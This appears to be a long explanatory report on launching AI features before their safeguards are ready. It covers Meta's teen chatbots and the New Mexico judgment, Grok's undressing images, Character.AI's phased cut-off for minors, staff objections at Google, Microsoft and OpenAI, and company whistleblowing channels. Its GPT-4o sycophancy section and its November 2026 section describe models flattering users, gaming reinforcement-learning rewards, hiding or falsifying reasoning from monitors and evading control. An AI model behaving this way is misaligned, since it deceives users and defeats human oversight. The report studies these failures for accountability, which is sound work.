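Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel said that Meta was developing a new version of the characters and did not want to build parental controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, which cites The Verge. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) noted that the announcement came days before the New Mexico trial. It also came one working day before the staff messages became public. Vogel's reason explains why Meta delayed the controls until the new version, but Meta could have left the old characters available to teenagers in the meantime, as it had for the previous two years. The trial is a likely reason it did not.

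After the suspension, teenagers would get the new characters only with parental controls, as staff had wanted from the start. In October 2026, more than two and a half years after staff had argued for such controls, Meta introduced them for its general assistant. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents can see which topics a teenager has asked about but cannot read the conversations. A Japanese report, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (CoRRiENTE, 2026), adds that the list of topics goes back seven days and that Meta launched the controls worldwide on 5 October.

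### The outcome in New Mexico

New Mexico's trial against Meta had two phases. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. The jury had to decide whether Meta had misinformed young people about the risks of its platforms. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyers had argued that the company often warned that harmful content gets past its safeguards.

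In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. Most of the evidence concerned how Facebook and Instagram keep children online and connect them with predators, so neither sum was awarded over the chatbots alone. Meta said it would appeal.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) deals with the chatbots directly. Meta had given the court extensive evidence that teenagers try to get round its age checks and other protections. But when the subject turned to chatbots, the judge wrote, Meta "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as intended. He held that a company should expect such misuse. This matters for the order of release because a company that can foresee a misuse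 can also test for it before launch.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. The decree will last five years, according to Hay, Knauth and Jones (2026) in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*.

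Taken literally, an order to "prevent" these conversations allows no errors, and no age predictor or classifier is free of errors. The judge did not specify an acceptable error rate, and he refused the state's request for a monitor to check on Meta. If the state thinks Meta is failing, it has to return to court. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, add that the order sets no deadline for the changes.

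They also point out that many of the changes depend on knowing users' ages. The judge told Meta to improve its age estimates, but KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he felt unable to order stricter age verification for young children because a federal privacy law restricts the collection of data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

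Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by 48 other states about addictive design and children's data. The deal did not include New Mexico, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*.

### Grok undresses people on X

In 2025 xAI released companions and permissive image tools for Grok. Then, on 29 December, it gave X users a feature for altering photographs of real people. A user could reply to someone's picture with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result publicly. Nothing effective stopped people from using it on strangers or children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, describe how requests to undress women and children then flooded Grok's account.

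Because Grok posted its images in public, outsiders could count them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced from 29 December to 9 January. It used AI to help sort the sample, then scaled the results up to the whole period. The last column below adds the margin of error from sampling alone, calculated with the formula for random samples given earlier.

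| | Images in the sample | Share | Estimated total | Margin from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3.0 million | ± 30,000 |
| Sexualised images that probably show children | about 100 | 0.5% | 23,000 | ± 4,500 |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats CCDH's overall figures for sexualised images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts the totals to rates of 190 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds.

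The sampling error is small, so the main doubt is whether the images were classified correctly. Deciding when a picture of someone in swimwear counts as sexualised takes judgement, and neither people nor software can reliably tell the age of a person in a synthetic image. The estimate for children is the most sensitive to these errors, because 50 misclassified pictures in the sample would change it by half. CCDH also did not check whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so the 3 million includes any images that people made of themselves.

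The New York Times separately estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within nine days. Its figure is lower than CCDH's mainly because it leaves out men and children and covers a shorter time. Since both analyses found totals in the millions, the scale is unlikely to be an artefact of CCDH's method.

X and xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers on 14 January to stop users from digitally undressing real people, according to Newswav. They also blocked it in places where such images are illegal.

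The first restriction, a paywall, came after 11 days and did little to prevent the harm. A paywall reduces the number of people who can use a tool and makes them easier to identify, but subscribers could still undress strangers in photographs. Blocking by location depends on where the user is, so it may not protect someone in a photograph who lives elsewhere. Only the barriers added on 14 January targeted the requests themselves. They seem to have covered X but not every other way of reaching Grok, since Engadget wrote the following week that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people.

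LexisNexis reports that several countries banned Grok altogether. A ban is a crude substitute for a safeguard because it also blocks every harmless use of the chatbot.

### Character.AI removes a feature in stages

Character.AI lets people create and talk to characters, including video-game heroes and imitations of celebrities. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18. Families had filed several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children, and lawmakers were pressing it to act. The lawsuits contain allegations and do not measure how common the harm was. Character.AI said it had listened to regulators and parents (TechBriefly, 2025).

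This was a staged rollout in reverse, in which the company took a feature away a little at a time:

1. From the announcement, minors could have open-ended chats for no more than two hours a day. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) reports that users whom the company identified as minors were moved to a version for teenagers that had existed since the previous year.
2. Over the following weeks the company would reduce the daily limit further.
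3. By 25 November it would end these chats for minors completely, including in the teen version.
4. Afterwards minors could still make videos, stories and images with characters, and could read their old chats.

Character.AI introduced its age checks at the same time. Its own model estimated a person's age from their interactions and other data. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* lists the type of character a person chose to talk to as one signal. The company also used outside services such as Persona, which handles appeals for ChatGPT, and could ask for a face scan or an identity document if the other methods did not establish the person's age.

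The teen version was a safeguard that Character.AI had added after releasing open-ended chats. When the company removed those chats from the teen version too, it gave up on making them safe for minors through filtering and relied on age checks to keep minors out. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the decision, while others questioned how the company would verify ages.

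### Why it is harder to remove a feature than to hold it back

Few people miss a feature they have never had, but a teenager who has talked to the same character every evening for a year may feel its removal as the loss of a friend. Plaintiffs and advocates worried most about the most attached users, and cutting those users off overnight could itself cause distress. Shrinking the limit over four weeks gives them time to adjust and their parents time to notice, although four weeks is short for someone who is strongly attached.

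The warning period also helps minors who want to stay. A teenager who suddenly meets a two-hour limit learns that the system has identified them as a minor, and has until the cut-off to try to get around it. They could open a new account, on which the age model has no data yet, or talk to characters that adults tend to prefer. Minors have less reason to try to fool the age model when the feature has not come out yet.

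The limits gave Character.AI a chance to find and correct many cases in which the model mistook adults for minors, while those errors still did little harm. An adult misclassified in early November lost some chat time and could ask for another check. Without the limits, the same adult would have lost all open-ended chats on 25 November. As with ChatGPT's appeals, this did not reveal minors whom the model mistook for adults.

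The biggest difference is what happens if the safeguard is late. OpenAI could postpone adult mode whenever age prediction fell short, and each postponement kept minors away from erotica. If Character.AI had postponed its cut-off until the age checks were accurate enough, minors would have kept using chats it had decided were unsuitable for them. It set a date instead of a required accuracy, so it had to accept whatever error rate the age checks had by late November.

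Removing a feature also affects people who have built something on it. Creators lose part of their audience, and EMARKETER notes that the removal could change how Character.AI targets advertising. Few such interests exist before a launch, when the company has only forecast revenue to weigh against the risk.

Meta avoided some of these difficulties because its teenage users could still talk to the general assistant, and because the suspension was meant to last only until the new characters were ready. Character.AI faced more of them because chatting with characters was its main product.

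### Who paid while the safeguards were missing

When a tool launches without a safeguard, adults don't have to show a passport to prove their age, and harmless requests aren't refused. The errors caused by the missing safeguard are all harmful uses that go unblocked, and the people harmed are rarely those who decided to launch.

At Meta and Character.AI, those people were teenagers, many of whom wanted the feature and did not think it was harmful. Their parents could not easily step in because the conversations were private. The women and children whom Grok undressed in images had a stronger complaint, because they had not asked for the tool, may never have used it, and had no setting to protect them. A company that tracked only user satisfaction would have seen that the new feature was popular and missed the harm.

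While OpenAI held adult mode back, by contrast, the visible errors fell on adults who got the teen version by mistake.

The companies paid later, if at all. The two New Mexico judgments against Meta total $942 million, less than two days' revenue for a company that took in $201 billion in 2025. They came more than two years after the chatbots' release, cover much more than the chatbots, and could still be overturned on appeal. Few product managers in early 2024 would have been far-sighted enough to let such a cost outweigh a faster launch.

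All three companies could have tested most of their eventual safeguards before a public release, though by different means.

Meta could have started by having its own rules read by a reviewer with the authority to strike out the passages on romance with children. This required no data from users. Testers could then have posed as 13-year-olds and tried to start a romance with each type of character, and a few hundred families could have tried the parental controls.

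xAI could have found its problem even faster. Employees could have uploaded pictures of themselves and typed the obvious requests. Sexual images of children are harder to test for, because making them is a crime in many countries, but testers can check whether a system refuses the request without letting it produce an image.

A small public trial would also have exposed the problem, though it would still have harmed some people. If xAI had given the feature to one per cent of users and they had behaved like the rest, Grok would have made about 46,000 images in 11 days, about 30,000 of them sexualised. The chance of finding no sexualised images in a random sample of ten would have been about 1 in 36,000. Engineers who checked a sample on the first day could have stopped the trial with far fewer victims.

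However, a trial of that size might have understated the danger. The requests spread partly because Grok answered in public and people copied what they saw. With few users there would have been less to copy, so the share of sexualised images might have been lower. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly say that only a wide release shows how a trend spreads, but xAI did not need to know how popular undressing strangers would become to block it.

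Character.AI's age model is the only safeguard here that its developers could not have fully tested without public users, because it estimates age from how people behave on the service. The company could still have limited minors to the story and video tools at first and run the model silently on their accounts. That test would have lacked some signals, such as which characters people chose to chat with. Face scans and identity documents do not depend on past behaviour, so the company could have tested these checks on paid volunteers of known age before it let anyone talk to a character.

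## When have staff said that a model was not ready for release?

The Meta staff who objected to romantic chatbots wanted the company to restrict one use of a product, while employees at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to releasing whole models and the products built around them. Disputes over these releases are harder to settle because a general-purpose model can fail in many unrelated ways, and no single error rate covers them all.

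### Google's Bard

Shortly before Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, it asked employees to try it. One called Bard "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, an employee had written that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong. These accounts come from Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which relies on internal documents and 18 current and former workers.

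These employees gave examples but did not measure how often Bard failed. Google could reply that other chatbots made the same mistakes, and some staff thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

Google also judged readiness more formally, by scoring products in categories such as child safety and fairness, its term for reducing bias. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told the group that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Child safety still required 100 per cent, but she suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for fairness, instead of 99. A lower requirement may be reasonable for an early trial, but if managers lower it when a launch is approaching, it no longer works as a check on that launch.

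In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group assessed Bard's risks and recommended blocking its release. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reports that, according to two people familiar with the process, Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said instead that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, it was not the reviewers' job to say whether Google should proceed.

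Gennai told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they had approved a limited launch with stronger protections and disclaimers. She does not deny changing the document, and the dispute is over how her changes affected it. Neither article reproduces the two versions. If both accounts are right about the parts they describe, the leaders received a list of risks but did not learn that the people who compiled it wanted to stop the launch.

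Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had already told those research and safety executives that releasing AI was the company's priority. Some replied that they would maintain safety standards, according to Gennai, who described the meeting in a recording that The New York Times reviewed. Google had held back an earlier chatbot, Meena, in 2020 because it considered the system too risky, so its reviews had once been able to stop a release.

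Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and said it had limited the release because of the internal debates. Neither article mentions a result that would have made Google stop this staged rollout.

### Microsoft's chatbot and image generator

In 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft raised similar concerns about a planned chatbot. They wrote that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft released the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023.

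Staff were concerned that Bing might weaken critical thinking across a society, which no test before launch could have confirmed or ruled out. They also raised narrower concerns that Microsoft could have measured, such as the false statements a chatbot might add to search results. But according to three people involved, the ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said that key people did have access to the data and that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results.

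Microsoft executives argued that some problems had to wait until after the launch. Sam Schillace, a technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things that could be fixed later. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing, said publicly that nobody can build the perfect product in a laboratory. Their argument works for faults that are easy to notice and reverse, but less well for a false medical answer that a user acts on right away.

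Microsoft had also tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had begun the test without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider rollout once it found out. He had heard this from others. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that Bing had run small trials with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

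Unlike the warnings about Bard, this complaint could be settled without testing the model, because it was about whether the board had approved the trial. Microsoft admitted that the board had not. The admission did not show whether the trial harmed anyone, or whether the board would have refused if Microsoft had asked.

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, objected to a product that was already public. In December 2023 he began testing, in his own time, Copilot Designer, an image generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He found harmless prompts could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and that the tool would draw teenagers with assault rifles. He asked Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards, or else to add warnings and change its age rating in Google's app store, where it was listed as suitable for everyone. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and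 to Microsoft's board.

Journalists at the television network CNBC repeated Jones's prompts and got similar images, so the evidence does not depend on his word. Microsoft then blocked several of the prompts but left the tool online. Blocking them dealt with his examples but not his objection that ordinary words could lead to such images, because nobody can list every word that might. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its own policies, but it did not publish a rate of harmful images that would have led it to withdraw the tool.

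### One week to test GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, one of the first major launches under its Preparedness Framework, which was then in its first version. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. Unnamed employees said they had felt pressured to hurry. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

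OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that the team had completed the tests but that the company was rethinking its approach. Staff and management therefore both accepted that the schedule was tight, but they disagreed about whether it had made the tests unreliable.

Later that year the Wall Street Journal reported, again citing unnamed sources, that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's safety report of August 2024 rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium", only just above "low". Both may describe the same result. Under the framework at the time, OpenAI could release a model rated medium, so this rating would not have blocked the launch even if OpenAI had known it in May. But an acceptable rating after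 the launch doesn't answer the staff's complaint that a week was too short to find out.

### The update that testers found "slightly off"

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best documented case of staff doubts before a release, because OpenAI published its own account of the decision. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions, which is known as sycophancy.

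OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. Each looked beneficial on its own. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to the scores that reward the model during reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review:

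| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some felt it was slightly off, mostly in tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No failure reported |
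| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers had to choose between the good results and what the company calls the "subjective flags" of its experts, and they decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

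### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs up and then judged it partly by counting them. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether the ratings rewarded the right behaviour. The testers were the only check that didn't depend on a score OpenAI had chosen in advance.

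A large trial can also make a poor measure look convincing. If 100,000 users compare an old answer with a new one and 52 per cent prefer the new one, the margin of error is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the preference is almost certainly real. But many people prefer flattery in the moment, and more data would only confirm that they do. The harm from a chatbot that agrees with everything may take weeks to appear. In its first statement, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

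Under the review rules, numbers also counted for more than impressions. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered people who set out to cause harm. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. It had no formal way to stop an update because of an unfavourable impression, so anyone who wanted to act on one had to argue for an exception.

The testers' objection that the model seemed "slightly off" was also vague about what would go wrong, for whom or how often. Some of it was about style, and a manager who heard it alongside several good results could take it for a matter of taste, so the decision is understandable. Still, OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and asked the testers to show which conversations bothered them. Users would have lost very little by keeping the old version in the meantime.

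OpenAI made several changes to its launch review afterwards:

- It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release on the strength of testers' impressions, even when the user trial looks good.
- It began to add tests for sycophancy to its review.
- It planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and comment on them directly.
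- It would announce even small updates and publish their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

The new rule gives testers a way to stop a launch, but the post doesn't specify who approves the model's behaviour or how many testers have to object. The same managers could hear the same complaint and again decide it was not serious enough. OpenAI has since held back at least one model for its behaviour, delaying GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns raised by its own researchers (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

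### Less time for tests

In April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for safety tests, when it had previously given them months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the work. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

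Both claims can be true. A computer can run 10,000 fixed questions in an hour, so a shorter schedule doesn't weaken that kind of test. Testers looking for new ways to misuse a model need time to try things, learn from failure and try again. If a company reports only how many tests it ran, readers can't tell whether those testers had enough time.

Outsiders also suspected Google of releasing a model before it had finished the tests. The safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro was short and late, and Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, as saying that the missing results suggested Google had not finished testing when it released the model, and perhaps still hadn't. He said Google might instead have had the results and decided to publish them only when every user got the model. The delay is evidence of poor disclosure, but it isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

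### Doubts about unreleased models in November 2026

The broadest report of staff doubts so far is an Axios article by Mills, published on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources said that in tests these models had become difficult and sometimes impossible to contain or control.

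The sources describe two technical problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by breaking the rules. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the most advanced models reportedly hide some of that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people who monitor them. The problems make each other worse, because a model that cheats and conceals it will look better in testing than one that cheats openly.

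Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, which would make the delay temporary. Others doubt it and say the companies should stop training new models altogether. Many of the arguments are about whether people can check a model that is more capable than they are. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, passing a safety test proves little about such a model, and more tests of the same kind won't help. To solve the problem, researchers would need a check that works even when the model is trying to defeat it.

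Keeping a model inside the company, one of the options under debate, would not fully satisfy either group. It would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would not help if the model itself is hard to control. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us".

OpenAI's spokesperson replied by citing new safety requirements, but Axios did not name the document that contains them. OpenAI had published a policy post six days earlier. According to IT之家's Chinese summary of the post, the company now wants stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases. This partly answers the staff, because it changes what OpenAI has to show before release, but it leaves open whether the current models meet that standard.

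The Axios report is good evidence that a serious dispute exists. More than two dozen sources is a large number for a story of this kind, and neither company denied the debate in its published reply. The report is much weaker evidence about the models. Axios published no test results, did not name the models and did not say how often they escaped control. The report also does not show what share of employees agrees with the sources, because some sources were outside the companies and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter.

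Evidence about other models supports the same conclusion. OpenAI has reported that its released Astra models can sometimes evade monitoring when testers tell them to. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested the lawsuit's allegations.

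Neither company announced a general halt to releases. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report, noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional use a week earlier, and had begun offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation the day before. The staff are worried about other systems, which have not been released, so a company can keep releasing models while its employees argue that the next ones should be held back.

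Some sources also fear that executives will put profit before safety. Politicians took up their warning the same day. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Public testimony could supply some details missing from the anonymous accounts, such as which tests the models failed.

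On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the six-week delay would move the next model's pre-training from November to January. He also introduced a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the state of the art. During those two weeks, the company will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Both measures give staff a fixed amount of time to look for problems, but someone still has to decide what finding would extend it.

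In an essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's proposal for industry-wide capability thresholds. They wrote that the main question for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that they would rather never build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, than give up human control over the future. The worried employees say something similar, but the two sides may still disagree about whether existing models can be monitored.

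### What would settle an objection

An employee's objection can be settled if both sides can agree, before they see the result, what would prove it right or wrong. That requires a stated test, a pass mark and a named person or group to decide.

Engineers could have turned the testers' vague objection to the April 2025 update into a test. If the testers had managed to say that the model agreed with people too easily, engineers could have written several hundred questions in which the user confidently states something false, given them to the old and new versions, and counted how often each one agreed. If the old version agreed in 10 per cent of cases and the new one in 15 per cent, about 700 answers from each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The models could produce the answers in minutes, though people might need a few days to write good questions and check the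 answers.

The company has to set the pass mark before anyone runs the test. For instance, it could require that the new version not agree with false statements measurably more often than the old one. If the mark is set after the results are in, both managers who want to launch and staff who oppose it can argue for whatever mark supports their position. If experience shows that the mark was wrong, the company can change it for the next model and explain why. Google's proposed fairness score of 80 or 85 per cent would have been easier to defend if Google had chosen it before it was in a hurry to launch.

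Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. With Bard, the reviewers thought they were advising on whether to launch, while Gennai thought they were only listing risks. She says that a group of senior leaders made the decision. With a written rule, the reviewers would have known where to send their recommendation, and the leaders would have had to accept or reject it openly. The result might have been the same, but each person would have been accountable for their part.

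OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. An employee who disagreed with a document's conclusion could then point to the step in the argument they think fails, which is easier to check than a general feeling that the model is unsafe.

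A strict demand for tests would have given OpenAI another reason to dismiss its testers' concerns in April 2025, when they noticed something before anyone could measure it. A company can instead treat such a doubt as grounds for a short delay, in which the people who raised it and the engineers try to write the missing test. If they can't write one, the named decision-maker still has to choose, but at least knows that the question is open.

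The hardest objection to settle, from the Axios report, is that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. A higher score on the same test can't rule this out, so engineers could test the monitoring instead. They could train or instruct a model to break a rule secretly, hide these cases among ordinary work, and count how many the monitors find without being told where to look. To pass, the monitors might have to find 95 per cent of several hundred cases. Even if they passed, staff who want training stopped could reasonably say that the test was too easy, because a model that hides its actions on instruction may do so less skilfully than one that has learned to hide them by itself.

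## What channels and legal protection do staff have?

An employee who cannot settle an objection with a manager can use an internal complaint channel, go to a government agency or, at a few companies, speak to outside evaluators who work alongside the staff. Companies generally promise not to punish people who raise concerns, but whether an employee can enforce that promise in court depends on the law. Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a feature before its safeguard is ready is often legal, so these laws may not protect an employee who objects to the release.

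### OpenAI's complaint process

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes misconduct, which mostly means breaking a law or a company policy, from "AI safety concerns". An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that a product could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include gaps in the launch process, weak protection against known misuse and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. An employee who thinks a safeguard is not ready therefore has a valid concern under the policy.

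OpenAI wants staff to raise these concerns first in ordinary discussions about research and launches. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline Compliance manages. The hotline accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is.

Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already handling the decision, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. Compliance aims to find out whether the right people are deciding with enough information, not whether they decided correctly. For example, if a launch team knows that an age classifier misses 12 per cent of minors and decides to launch anyway, Compliance could close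 a complaint about the decision because the team knew the error rate.

When staff report misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some kinds of cases, it may ask the reporter about retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. For safety concerns, the policy sets no such deadlines. Compliance tells the reporter when the review is over, which could be after the launch.

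OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. When Delaware's attorney general agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the terms confirmed that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. But the policy gives staff no direct way to raise a safety concern with the committee. Compliance decides whether to involve the committee, and the employee has no right to appeal.

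### Anthropic's reporting policy and its Trust

Anthropic had not yet published its whistleblowing policy when it answered the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey published in November 2025. It released part of the policy that December. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the released document. It comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns.

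The published policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under internal rules that Anthropic has not released. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service. When the policy came out, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president. Under the 2025 rules, the officer was also one of the two people who approved launches, so an employee who thought a launch had broken the Responsible Scaling Policy had to report it to someone who had approved it.

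Anthropic revised the process in February 2026. It added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

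A channel for reporting breaches covers only what the company has promised to do. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause development, so an employee who thinks the company should pause can still argue for it, but can no longer report a failure to pause as a breach.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its board. Anthropic consults the Trust when changing its Responsible Scaling Policy. Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026) reports that since April the Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewer. The Trust is not set up to handle staff complaints, and it influences launches indirectly, by choosing directors who can overrule managers.

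### What the other companies publish

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns, bans retaliation and covers contractors as well as employees. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body, if any, can stop a release without the agreement of Google DeepMind's executives.

Meta has a whistleblower policy that its staff can read but the public cannot. In 2026 it was preparing a separate process for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would go to Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a whistleblower policy, but did not publish it. It has also said that employees may report imminent threats to public safety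 to government agencies.

Microsoft was not among the companies graded, but the Future of Life Institute lists it among the large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Company-wide figures show whether people use the reporting system, but not what happened to a particular warning about a model.

| Company | Who receives a safety complaint | Can it be anonymous? | Can the recipient stop a launch? | Does the company publish results? |
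|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance, which may involve the board's committee | Yes | Compliance has no stated power to do so; the committee can | No |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with more channels since February 2026 | Yes | The officer shared the final decision under the 2025 rules | No |
| Google DeepMind | Several contacts under Google's code of conduct | Unclear from the comparison | No published rule | No |
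| Meta | A governance body and two senior managers, under the planned process | Yes, under the planned process | No published rule | No |
| Microsoft | Its compliance staff | Yes | No published rule | Yes, as annual totals |
| xAI | Unknown, because the policy is private | Unknown | No published rule | No |

### How good the policies are

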